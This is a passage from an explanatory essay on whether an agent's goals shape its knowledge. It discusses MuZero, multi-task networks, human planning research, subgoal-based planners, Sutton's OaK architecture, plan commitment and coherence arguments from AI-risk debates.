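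This is good evidence that goals should shape a model if its capacity is limited and we know how the model will be used. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restates the advantage as the freedom to ignore anything unrelated to the task.

### What MuZero learned

The best-known program with a model of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules its planner would need. It also played Atari video games, scoring 713,387 at *Alien*, for example, where the human reference score is 6,371. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes its network as three functions. The first turns what MuZero has observed into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. The third takes an internal state and predicts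 its value and which actions the search will favour.

In training, MuZero runs this model several steps ahead and compares its predicted rewards, values and actions with better figures from real play and from search. It never has to predict the next screen image, so nothing in training requires the internal state to represent a background cloud that doesn't affect the score. If goals can make a network encode only what is relevant to them, we would expect to see this in MuZero.

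In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how accurate such a model is. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (the pole-balancing task), 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a craft has to land safely, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the reward the agent's model predicted with the reward the sequence actually earned.

For the actions MuZero itself would take, the predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead and got steadily worse up to the limit of ten steps, or five in Breakout. Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its reward. A model from early in training was also poor at judging the better policy that the same agent would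 have later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander.

He and colleagues next ran MuZero's search with its learned model but without its learned preferences about which actions to try. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced MuZero's estimates of how good a position is with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. MuZero normally avoids this problem because its preferences keep the search among actions whose outcomes its model predicts well.

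So MuZero's knowledge is narrower than its training objective alone would suggest. It depends on the agent's habits as well as its goal, and would be little help to a player trying something new. But this isn't clear evidence that the goal is responsible, because MuZero learned from its own games, and any model predicts worse in situations that were rare in its data. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train a model to predict the screen, using the same games, and give it the same tests. He et al. leave that comparison to future work, and suspect that models with a richer training signal may generalise better when data is limited.

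They also measured errors in predicted reward, which don't show what the internal state contains. A network may encode the cloud even if training doesn't require it to, since training doesn't penalise it for doing so. Value equivalence describes what an agent can safely leave out, but it doesn't establish that a trained network leaves it out.

### Networks trained on many tasks

Researchers have tested the other half of the lesson, about many goals, more directly. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, built an artificial world in which five hidden numbers describe every object, as colour and shape might describe a berry. One network scrambled the five numbers into a pattern of activity with close to 200 dimensions. A second network received only this pattern and learned to answer yes-or-no questions about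 the object. Each question divided the space of the five numbers along a random straight boundary, so the answer typically depended on all five.

Johnston and Fusi tested whether the second network recovered the five numbers, even though it had not been trained to output them. They trained a simple classifier to answer a new yes-or-no question from the network's activity, using objects from one half of the space, and then tested it on objects from the other half. The classifier can succeed only if the network lays out the two halves in the same way.

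When the network had one question to answer, its activity collapsed onto a single line running from "no" to "yes", and it discarded most other information, as in the door robot example. With eight questions, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time in the half it had never seen. With nine, a stricter test that read off the value of one hidden number reached an r² above 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect reading. When each question applied to only part of the space, the network needed 14 questions to reach the same standards.

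Once the network had learned to answer ten questions, a classifier that learned a new question from the network's activity did almost as well as one that had the five hidden numbers to work from. A network of this kind can therefore reuse what it has learned about its world when it gets a new task.

The kind of task matters as well as the number of tasks. Johnston and Fusi also tried questions with no simple structure. They cut the space into blocks and randomly assigned each block the answer "yes" or "no". A network trained on 15 of these questions didn't recover the hidden numbers. Knowing the answers to one random question barely helps predict the answers to another, so the questions have no common structure for the network to represent. When the network also learned 15 questions with straight boundaries, it kept a good representation of the hidden numbers even with more than 45 random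 questions.

Animals' needs are probably more like the straight-boundary questions. Finding food, keeping warm and escaping from predators all depend on where things are and how far away they are, so an animal that knows those facts can use them for all three. But this is a guess about the natural world, and the experiment's design assumes this shared structure.

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) studied a network that receives a series of noisy observations of an object described by D hidden numbers. The network has to give the correct probability of "yes" for each of several questions, each with a straight boundary between "yes" and "no". They proved that if there are at least D questions and their boundaries point in enough different directions, the network's internal state must contain the best estimate of all D numbers.

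The proof converts confidence into distance. Suppose a hiker measures her position with a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is about 100 metres in each direction. If she correctly says there is an 84% chance that she is north of a straight road, her best estimate must put her 100 metres north of it, because a normally distributed error has an 84% chance of being less than one standard deviation above its mean. An answer of 50% would put her on the road itself. If she also says there is a 16% chance that she is east of a river that runs at right angles to the road, her best estimate puts her 100 metres west of the river. Anyone who hears both answers can mark her estimated position on a map. In general, after t observations with noise of size σ, her estimated distance from a boundary is (σ/√t) × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is her answer and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of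 standard deviations.

If the road question were the only one, she would only need to know how far north or south she was. If she knew her exact position, she would answer either 0% or 100%, which gives the side of the road but not her distance from it. The theorem therefore needs noise, and Vafidis and colleagues found that a network trained without it didn't form the same two-dimensional map of its hidden numbers.

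In their experiments with two hidden numbers, they trained a probe to read both numbers from the network's activity in three quarters of the space and tested it in the remaining quarter. Its median r² in that quarter was 0.96 across five networks, compared with 0.97 for a probe trained on the whole space. The result held for several kinds of network, including small versions of the transformer, the design behind large language models. Transformers did well with as few as two questions. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than hidden numbers. An earlier study, *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), also found that training one network on several tasks seems to make it more likely to separate the factors behind its data.

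The robot separates the factors when it stores position, key, lamp and colour as four features that it can combine. Separating factors could also explain why two learners with different goals end up with similar knowledge. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that networks and people come to share concepts when their everyday tasks, taken together, cover the same features of the world, even if the tasks themselves differ.

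These results support the encoding claim in one respect. The networks recovered the hidden numbers because their tasks depended on them, and Vafidis and colleagues say that richer tasks produce a finer-grained model of the world. If the objects had a sixth property that affected none of the questions, the argument would give no reason to expect the network to encode it. Training on many tasks therefore makes knowledge neutral between those tasks and others that depend on the same features, but not between all possible tasks.

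The tasks in these experiments also only loosely resemble goals, because the networks answer questions and don't have to bring about any outcome. However, Johnston and Fusi report the same effect with reinforcement learning, and there is a related theorem about agents that can achieve many goals. Vafidis's theorem doesn't depend on how a system became good at its tasks. It would apply to a network that learned to give the right probabilities purely by prediction, without having a goal at any stage.

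### How people simplify

People have many goals and limited attention, and they seem to handle this by simplifying for one goal at a time. In Ho and colleagues' theory of value-guided construal, a person making a plan first chooses which parts of the situation to represent. The worth of this simplified version, called a construal, is the value of carrying out the resulting plan in the real situation, minus a penalty for the effort of keeping the construal's parts in mind.

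Suppose a woman is crossing a yard with a parked van and a pond. She gets 10 points for reaching the gate and loses 1 for each object she keeps in mind. The van is in her way, and if she forgets it she will have to make a detour, which loses her 3 points. The pond is off in a corner. She scores 10 − 2 = 8 if she keeps both in mind, 10 − 3 = 7 if she keeps neither, and 10 − 1 = 9 if she keeps only the van. So she should represent the yard as containing only the van. If her goal were to feed the ducks on the pond, she would need to include the pond too.

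*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested the theory on people planning in mazes with obstacles. The researchers' preregistered predictions explained which obstacles people were aware of and which they could recall. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to driving. An overtaking driver who thinks only about the car he is passing risks hitting another car in the passing lane, so he benefits from representing that one too. The 2025 paper notes that the earlier work used simple settings to keep the experiments tightly controlled, so it is less certain that people simplify a busy road in the same way.

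The recall results support a modest version of the encoding claim, since people's plans affected what they remembered about a maze. But the obstacles they recalled poorly were still obstacles to them. They had left some particular objects out of their construal of the maze, and nothing suggests that their general categories had changed. To choose a good construal, a person also needs to know something about what she is leaving out.

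The brain's response to an object also changes with the goal. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews several such findings. In one experiment, monkeys judged either the colour of moving dots or their direction, depending on a cue, and the prefrontal cortex responded differently to the same dots in the two tasks. In another, people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose, not just which object it was.

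These people could switch from boats to fires without learning anything new about the objects, so they must have already known both how heavy each object was and how well it would burn. The goal determined which of these facts mattered at the time. This is evidence for the use claim, because it shows that goals change the brain's temporary representation of an object. It doesn't show how the brain stores knowledge when the person isn't using it for a goal.

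Wishes can distort perception too, within limits. Molinaro and Collins describe a study in which people judged whether a blend of a face and a landscape contained more face or more landscape. They earned money for being right, and a bonus whenever the correct answer was, for example, "face", regardless of what they had answered. They gained nothing by favouring "face", but both their answers and their brain activity were biased towards it. The pictures were ambiguous, however, which left room for wishes to influence the judgement.

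Categories are a better test of the encoding claim, because they last longer than plans. In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou described ad hoc categories, which people make up to serve a goal. An example is "things to sell at a garage sale", which might include a lamp, a bicycle and a box of records. These have little in common apart from the goal. Barsalou found that people judge some members to be better examples than others, as they do with common categories such as fruit or furniture. But he found that ad hoc categories are much less well established in memory than common ones. People apparently build them on the spot, from knowledge already stored in another form.

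A goal that someone pursues every working day might have a more lasting effect on how they organise their knowledge. In 1997 Medin and colleagues asked several kinds of tree expert to sort trees into groups. Taxonomists and the workers who maintained city parks sorted mostly by physical features, though the two groups weighted those features differently. Landscapers sorted by what the trees were useful for. This looks like strong support for the encoding claim, because the experts had similar kinds of knowledge but their jobs had given them different categories.

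Medin and colleagues then asked the experts which trees would share a property. The taxonomists and park workers relied on the same groups they had used for sorting, but the landscapers didn't. Landscaping had given them an extra way to group trees, but they still knew other ways in which trees resemble one another, and they used that knowledge when the question was about the trees themselves rather than where to plant them.

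## Dividing goals into subgoals

Planning might shape knowledge more deeply than a landscaper's job does, because a planner divides its goal into subgoals. These are intermediate conditions that it pursues in order to reach a further goal. If it stores what it learns under those subgoals, its goals have structured its knowledge, as the encoding claim requires. How far this supports the claim depends on whether each subgoal serves one final goal or many.

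### What subgoals save

In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a program called the General Problem Solver around means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action isn't possible yet, the program makes the missing condition a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

Suppose a man wants to hang a picture. The wall has no hook, and he needs a drill to fit one. The drill's battery is flat, so he has to fetch the charger from the shed and charge it. To plan like this, he needs to know which actions remove which differences between his current situation and the one he wants. He would use the same knowledge about flat batteries if he needed the drill to build a bookcase. His knowledge is arranged by kinds of difference, and the final goal only determines which parts of it he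 looks up. He can work out this arrangement from neutral facts about what each action requires and what it changes. If he knows that chargers fill batteries, he can reason backwards from a flat battery to the charger.

Subgoals can greatly reduce the amount of search an agent needs to do. Suppose an agent can choose between 10 actions at each step and needs 12 steps to reach its goal. There are 10¹² possible sequences, and checking a million of them per second would take more than 11 days. If the agent knows two conditions that it should reach after steps 4 and 8, it only has to make three searches of 10⁴ sequences each, which take 0.03 seconds in total. The computer scientist Richard Korf analysed this kind of reduction in 1987.

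The saving grows with the length of the plan. If there is always a good subgoal four steps ahead, the search for a 24-step plan has to consider 6 × 10⁴ sequences, twice as many as for a 12-step plan. Without subgoals, it has to consider 10²⁴. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* identifies assumptions under which planning in levels, from a rough outline down to the details, reduces the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

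Those assumptions matter because badly placed subgoals save much less. If the two intermediate conditions come after steps 1 and 2, the last stretch still takes 10 steps, and the agent must consider slightly more than 10¹⁰ sequences. If they lie off the direct route, so that each stretch takes 6 steps, the search is still short (3 × 10⁶ sequences), but the plan has 18 steps when 12 would do. A subgoal can also lead to a dead end. A student who takes a full-time job to pay for a long trip may find that the job leaves her no time to travel, and have to find another way to raise the money. Experiments with two early planning programs, Abstrips and AbTweak, found that planning in levels made search more efficient only when the program could fill in the details of most of its outlines.

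The calculation also holds only if the subgoals are already known. If there are 10,000 candidates for each of the two intermediate conditions, there are 10⁸ pairs. Testing them one pair at a time could take 3 × 10¹² sequences, which is more than a search without subgoals would take.

Sometimes the natural subgoals also interfere with one another. Korf (1985) gave the example of the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, where the obvious approach is to put the small cubes in place one after another. Every method known at the time had to disturb some of the cubes already placed. Korf solved this by searching for macro-operators, which are fixed sequences of turns. A sequence may move the earlier cubes along the way, but it returns them to their places and puts one more in place. Such a sequence is worth remembering only because of the subgoal it achieves, so this knowledge is organised around subgoals.

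### Storing solved subproblems

A program can also build up this kind of knowledge itself. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1986) describes how Soar, a program architecture intended for general intelligence, learns from its subgoals. When Soar can't determine what to do next, it sets a subgoal to work it out. Once it has an answer, it stores a rule called a chunk. The rule's conditions are the features of the original situation that Soar used to find the answer, and its action is the answer itself. When those conditions hold again, the rule supplies the answer without a subgoal.

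Suppose a cook is unsure which of two dishes to put in a narrow oven. She compares their widths with the oven's and chooses the narrower one. If she learned as Soar does, her new rule, or chunk, would include widths but not colours, because she didn't use the colours. The rule is a state abstraction made for one subgoal, and she could use it for lasagne or bread. But if she had also thought about how deep a lasagne needs to be, the rule would have lasagne as a condition and wouldn't apply to bread. How widely a chunk applies therefore depends on whether the reasoning that produced it used the final goal.

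Chunking was much narrower at first. Laird and colleagues explain that a 1983 version learned simple perceptual and motor skills using a fixed hierarchy of goals. It worked from the bottom up, storing a chunk for a goal only after it had stored chunks for all of that goal's subgoals. By 1986, Soar could learn macro-operators like Korf's.

Storing every answer has a cost, however, because a program has to check whether each rule applies. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that learned rules are useful only if they save more than these checks cost. He was working on Prodigy, a planner that learned rules for avoiding dead ends and choosing promising paths. The worth of a rule at each decision is

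utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds of search when it applies, and it applies to one decision in 50, so it saves an average of 4 milliseconds per decision. The rule is worth keeping if checking it takes 1 millisecond per decision, but it slows the program down if its conditions are complicated and checking them takes 6. Minton's system estimated how much time each learned rule saved and how much time it took to check.

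*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes the time spent checking a single, very slow rule from the total time spent checking many rules. Even if each rule takes only a hundredth of a millisecond to check, 10,000 of them add a tenth of a second to every decision.

A rule for a subgoal that helps with only one rare goal will seldom apply, so it is likely to take more effort than it saves. An agent that keeps only the rules that save more effort than they take will therefore tend to keep rules for subgoals that many goals share, because those rules apply often.

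### Skills and predictions

In 1999, Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh worked out a way to plan with longer stretches of behaviour, which they called options. An option consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop, and in the original version also a set of situations in which it can start. For example, walking to the station is an option with a policy of following a certain route and a rule of stopping on arrival.

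An agent can learn a model of an option just as it can of a single action. The model predicts how much reward the agent will collect on the way and where it will be when it stops. The agent can then plan by updating its estimate of the value v of each state s:

v(s) ← max_o [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) v(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the expected reward during option o, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in state s′, reduced more the longer the option takes. The sum covers all states in which the option might end. Suppose a commuter loses 2 points by walking to the station, which is worth 10 to her, and loses 1 by walking to a bus stop, which is worth 6. If she ignores the delay, the station scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the bus stop 6 − 1 = 5. These scores let her compare the two walks without considering their individual steps.

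It is less clear which options an agent should learn. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to learn the option of reaching a doorway. The simulated world had two rooms, with 72 cells in all. The agent started in one room and earned 1 point for reaching a goal in the other, but it lost 1 point for every step it took in a field between the start and the doorway. One version of the option took the shortest path to the doorway, straight across the field, while the other took account of the reward and went round the field.

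Planning found the best policy in every case. Compared with using single actions alone, it was much faster with the option that avoided the field and slower with the shortest-path option. Perhaps, as in Minton's work, the planner was slower because it had to consider an extra option in every state, and that option was rarely useful. In a larger world with four rooms and some randomness, options that respected the reward were also much more likely to be useful than three other kinds.

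To learn such an option, the agent tries to earn as much reward as it can on the way and to stop somewhere valuable. It measures the value of stopping in state s by

z(s) = v(s) + (w_high − w) × x(s)

where x(s) is the strength of some feature, such as being at the doorway, w is the feature's present contribution to value, and w_high is one of the highest contributions it has had. For a hiker who isn't thirsty, a well might be worth 1 point, but on a hot day it might be worth 9. While she practises getting to the well, she gives herself a bonus of 9 − 1 = 8 for reaching it, so that she will know a good route when she needs water. Sutton and colleagues note that such options are worth learning only for features whose contribution to value changes, because otherwise the agent could learn the value once and would never need to plan again.

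Her route still reflects some of her other goals. If she is afraid of snakes, she will learn a way to the well that avoids long grass, while someone who isn't afraid would learn a shorter one. She can use her route whenever she walks to the well, as long as she stays afraid of snakes. If she loses that fear, the route she has stored is longer than it needs to be. This does support the encoding claim, but the goal that shapes the skill is avoiding snakes, which she has wherever she is going.

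Sutton had earlier tried a similar form for knowledge in general. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) divides a robot's knowledge among many small learners called demons, each of which answers one question. A question specifies a way of behaving, a quantity to add up at each step, a condition for stopping, and an amount to add at the end. For example, one question could be how soon the robot will hit something if it keeps driving forward. The behaviour is then "always forward", the quantity is 1 per step, the stopping condition is that the front sensor detects an obstacle, and nothing is added at the end.

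The total has the same mathematical form as the reward an agent tries to maximise, but the robot doesn't have to try to increase it. The demon's prediction is accurate if it matches the number of steps the robot would take. This gives knowledge a standard of truth that doesn't depend on the agent's reward, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's later claim that there is no truth without a goal.

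Some demons only make predictions, while others learn how to achieve a goal. In one experiment, eight demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor while the robot spun left and right at random. After 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second, all eight had learned close to optimal behaviour. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in turn would have taken about twice as long. In another experiment, the robot wandered around a pen at random for eight and a half hours. A demon learned from this data how to get to a light, and when the researchers gave it control, the robot typically turned and drove straight there. Like Tolman and Honzik's rats, the robot had explored without heading for the place it would later need to reach, but the demon's goal did determine what the demon learned from that exploration.

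The researchers chose the questions themselves and left using the answers for planning to future work. They ran thousands of demons at once on laptop computers. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) reports that the robot had already learned thousands of predictions accurately in real time, but only about one way of behaving at a time. The paper set out to remove that limit.

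### OaK

In Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", the agent finds its own subgoals. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps that the agent repeats continually. Sutton illustrates the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys.

1. Build a feature. The baby comes to recognise a rattling sound.
2. Pose the subproblem of attaining it. She tries to make the sound happen again.
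3. Learn an option that solves the subproblem. She learns to grasp the rattle and shake it until it makes the sound.
4. Learn a model of the option. She learns what shaking the rattle leads to, for example that her father looks round.
5. Plan with the model. When she wants her father's attention, she can choose between shaking the rattle and crying.

The baby gains her knowledge of rattles by pursuing a goal, so the acquisition claim is true of her. But she set herself that goal in play, before she had any use for the result. She learns a fact about cause and effect, which she can later use to annoy her sister. The agent in OaK similarly sets itself subproblems whose solutions may help it earn reward later.

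An agent that never stops building features will run into Minton's problem. In the version Sutton presented in 2025, the agent ranks its features, sets itself subproblems only for the highest-ranked ones, and tracks how useful everything has been. This should help, but the ranking has to identify useful subproblems before the agent has spent much time on them.

The 2022 experiments covered the last four steps of this design, but in small simulated worlds whose features the researchers supplied. In the two-room world, each cell was its own feature. No large-scale version of OaK exists. Sutton said in a lecture at MIT in May 2026 that the main reason was the lack of reliable continual learning (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, in the student newspaper The Tech, 2026). Neural networks that keep learning tend to forget what they knew or lose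 the ability to learn anything new. Researchers also lack a good method for building new features out of existing ones.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on this. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". One of his remedies for forgetting gives each connection in the network its own learning speed, so most connections barely change when the network learns something new. Another is an algorithm that keeps adding units with random connections, to maintain the variety a network normally has only at the start of training. He told Sequoia Capital that he hopes to combine such methods in the next couple of years.

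In the same interview, Sutton said the field had no examples of agents learning a model and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample. MuZero is a clear counterexample, since it learned its own model and used it to plan at a superhuman level. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on "self-discovered abstractions". The narrower claim is more defensible, because MuZero's model predicts the result of one move at a time.

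Some work challenges even the narrower claim. *OptionZero* (2025) aims to discover options and plan with them, without predefined options or expert data. It also cites a 2023 study in which Kenny Young and Sutton himself learned options and combined them with search. But finding useful sequences of actions is easier than what OaK requires of an agent, which must keep inventing features and building new subproblems on old ones.

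Other recent work is about reusing options. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for subtasks that recur in different tasks and need only local information, so that an agent can use the same solution in each. It describes a trade-off between many short options and a few long ones. Short options fit into more plans, but the planner has to combine more of them. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, describes methods that link options so that each ends where another can begin. These links are uncertain, so an agent has to estimate how likely a whole plan is to work. If each link holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a plan with ten links works only about 35% of the time. The overview also finds no clear account yet of what makes such structure good or which problems it helps with.

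### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans also control what people think about. People don't have time to reconsider everything at each moment, so they decide some questions in advance and don't normally reopen them. Their plans are usually incomplete, so they still have to work out the means to their ends.

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her brother in another city at the weekend. She now has to work out which train to take and who will feed her cat. When a friend offers her a concert ticket for Saturday, she says no without considering whether she would enjoy it more than the visit, because the concert doesn't fit her plan. Something very important could still make her reconsider, but most things won't.

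This supports the use claim well, since her plan determines which of the things she knows come to mind. It also supports the acquisition claim, because she will look up Saturday's trains and not Tuesday's. But the timetable she consults, and what she remembers of it, would be just as useful to someone going to the same city for a football match.

A robot that sticks to a plan spends less time thinking but may miss a better option. *Introducing the Tileworld* presented a simulated world for studying this trade-off, where a robot has to act while its surroundings change unpredictably. The hypothesis was that the best way for the robot to manage its thinking depends on the environment.

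In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested agents in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and later vanish and an agent scores by reaching them in time. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a plan had become hopeless and took advantage of new opportunities.

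Suppose every hole is five steps away and making a plan takes as long as taking a step. A bold agent plans once and walks five steps, so it reaches a hole every 6 units of time. A cautious agent plans before each step, so it takes 10 units. In 60 units, the bold agent reaches ten holes and the cautious one reaches six. But if most holes vanish after three steps, the bold agent spends much of its time walking to holes that are no longer there.

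Ideally, an agent would reconsider its plan only when that would change the plan. It usually can't know this without reconsidering, and the value of a computation is hard to calculate for the same reason. Later experiments repeated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's work, and again found that the benefit of sticking to a plan depends on the environment.

All these agents had the same final goal of scoring points. A bold agent on its way to a hole uses only the knowledge that helps it reach that hole, even if there is now a better one nearby, and in a slowly changing world this earns it more points. The experiments show that an agent can serve its final goal better by not thinking about it for a while, but they don't show how an agent should store its knowledge.

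### Final goals or shared subproblems

Most of these designs organise knowledge by subproblems that different final goals can share, which is efficient. Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot works in a building with two floors, 30 rooms on each floor and one lift. If it stores a separate route for every journey between floors, it needs 30 × 30 = 900 routes going up and another 900 going down. If it treats reaching the lift as a subproblem, it needs only one route from each room to the lift and one from the lift to each room, or 120 in total.

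If the robot only ever delivers to one room, the advantage disappears, because it needs either 30 direct routes from the other floor or 31 routes using the lift (30 to the lift and one from the lift to the room). An agent with a single goal can therefore store its knowledge under that goal without needing more storage, but an agent with many goals does better to store it under the subproblems they share. The previous section's experiments on networks with many tasks also suggest this.

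The best subproblems also depend heavily on the world. Reaching the lift is a good subgoal for anyone who wants to change floors, because there is no other way between them. Two robots with quite different jobs would both learn to reach it and could share what they learned. Goals still have some influence. A robot that never leaves its floor has no reason to learn the way to the lift, and one that has to avoid wet surfaces will learn a different route.

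A defender of the encoding claim could reply that knowing how to reach a lift is still knowing how to attain something. This is true, and it is the best case for saying that planning organises knowledge around goals. But the reply makes the claim much weaker, because almost any condition can be a subgoal for someone. Knowing how to reach each of a thousand conditions is close to knowing how the world works, and Horde's robot learned some of this while moving at random.

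These designs also can't show that a general intelligence has to organise its knowledge this way, because Newell, Laird and Sutton built the subgoals in. A separate question is whether a system without built-in subgoals would have to develop something similar to perform well.

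## What competent behaviour implies about internal structure

If a system could perform well only with a certain kind of internal structure, training it to perform well would produce that structure, even if nobody planned it. Several arguments in the theory of agents use this reasoning to try to infer an agent's goals or knowledge from its competence. The best-known arguments are about goals, but they prove less than many people have thought, and the strongest results are about knowledge.

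### Coherence arguments

A coherence argument tries to show that a capable agent must act as if it were maximising a single quantity. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea and pays to swap it for cocoa, then the cocoa for coffee, then the coffee for tea. He has tea again but is three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could repeat it until the man had no money left.

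A sufficiently advanced agent, the argument continues, would not let this happen, so its preferences must be consistent. An agent with consistent preferences maximises expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how much it prefers an outcome, and expected utility is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This last step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that an agent's choices among gambles fit this description if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

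- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% is the same in both cases, and likewise for any other percentage.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

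Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, objected in 2018 that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot's motors follow a long list of random numbers, so that it just twitches. We can define a utility function that is 1 as long as every movement has matched the list, and 0 forever once one doesn't. The robot maximises this function, but it isn't trying to bring anything about, and it won't look for a socket when its battery runs low.

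*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also defends a connection. One possible connection is that an agent with some goals in the world has a reason to drop any habits that frustrate them, and becomes more goal-directed as it does so.

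Selection could have the same effect. Suppose a man in a trading game doesn't care about money and only wants the price of wool to reach 777. He will buy high and sell low, and by his own standards he has made no mistake. But he will soon be out of the game, and the remaining players will be the ones who want money and handle it consistently. AI developers exert a similar pressure when they train models on results, since a strategy that keeps undoing its own progress scores badly. This is a reasonable argument for expecting AI systems that pursue outcomes, but it depends on a prediction about how people will train them, which can't be derived from a theorem about preferences.

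Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacked an earlier step. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI risk proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from the four conditions and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments show that a person with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

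Thornley thinks a capable agent could do without the completeness condition. Suppose a woman can't choose between a job as a nurse and a job as a boatbuilder. If she were indifferent, an extra £10 a year for nursing would make her choose nursing. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. This seems to expose her to a money pump. She could swap the nursing job with the extra £10 for the boatbuilding job, and then swap that for the nursing job without the extra £10. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a worse job than the one she started with.

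She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley proves that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers it will get, and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions in 2022, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

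Some critics replied that the theorems are plainly about a kind of coherence, despite Thornley's title. This is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't supply the missing proof. *Let's look for coherence theorems* then stated the disputed claim more precisely and set out to prove it false in general.

Even if a coherence argument succeeded, we would learn little from it about how an agent stores its knowledge. It would show that an observer can describe the agent's choices as if they came from a utility function. Leonard Savage's version of the theorem also derives the agent's beliefs from its choices, but these too are "as if" beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may be possible to assign a definite world model to an agent that acts completely at random, even though such an agent need not have learned anything about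 the world.

### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a less formal argument that avoids utility functions. Unexpected problems arise often in long tasks, so an agent that completes them has to notice when it is off course and find another way to its target. If it keeps returning to the same target whatever gets in its way, an observer can reasonably say that it wants the target. Soares uses "wants" in a behaviourist sense, to describe what the agent does, not what it feels. He thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI systems to succeed at such tasks without wanting things more in this sense.

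Suppose a builder has a year to finish a house, and each month there is a 10% chance of a setback that would wreck his plan. If he can only follow that plan, his chance of finishing is 0.9¹², or about 28%. If he can find a way round nine setbacks in ten, his chance of getting through each month rises to 99%, and his chance of finishing rises to about 89%. His success depends more on being able to recover as the task gets longer.

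Soares gives a good argument that long tasks require persistent behaviour, but the behaviour only needs to persist until the task is done. The builder may be following a client's plans and forget the house once he is paid. So the argument supports what the opening section calls a given goal just as well as a standing one.

Competent behaviour also doesn't show which part of a system has the goals. A critic of the argument predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing novels with foreshadowing, without general goals that carried over between situations. He expected most of the agency to come from software that prompts a language model to plan, criticise its plan, carry it out and summarise the result. The whole system might then pursue a target persistently, while the model inside it worked more like a calculator in an accountant's office. Another participant replied that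 nobody could settle a bet on this, because nobody knew how to measure whether a system is a tool or an agent. That seems right as long as the test measures only behaviour.

### Regulators as models

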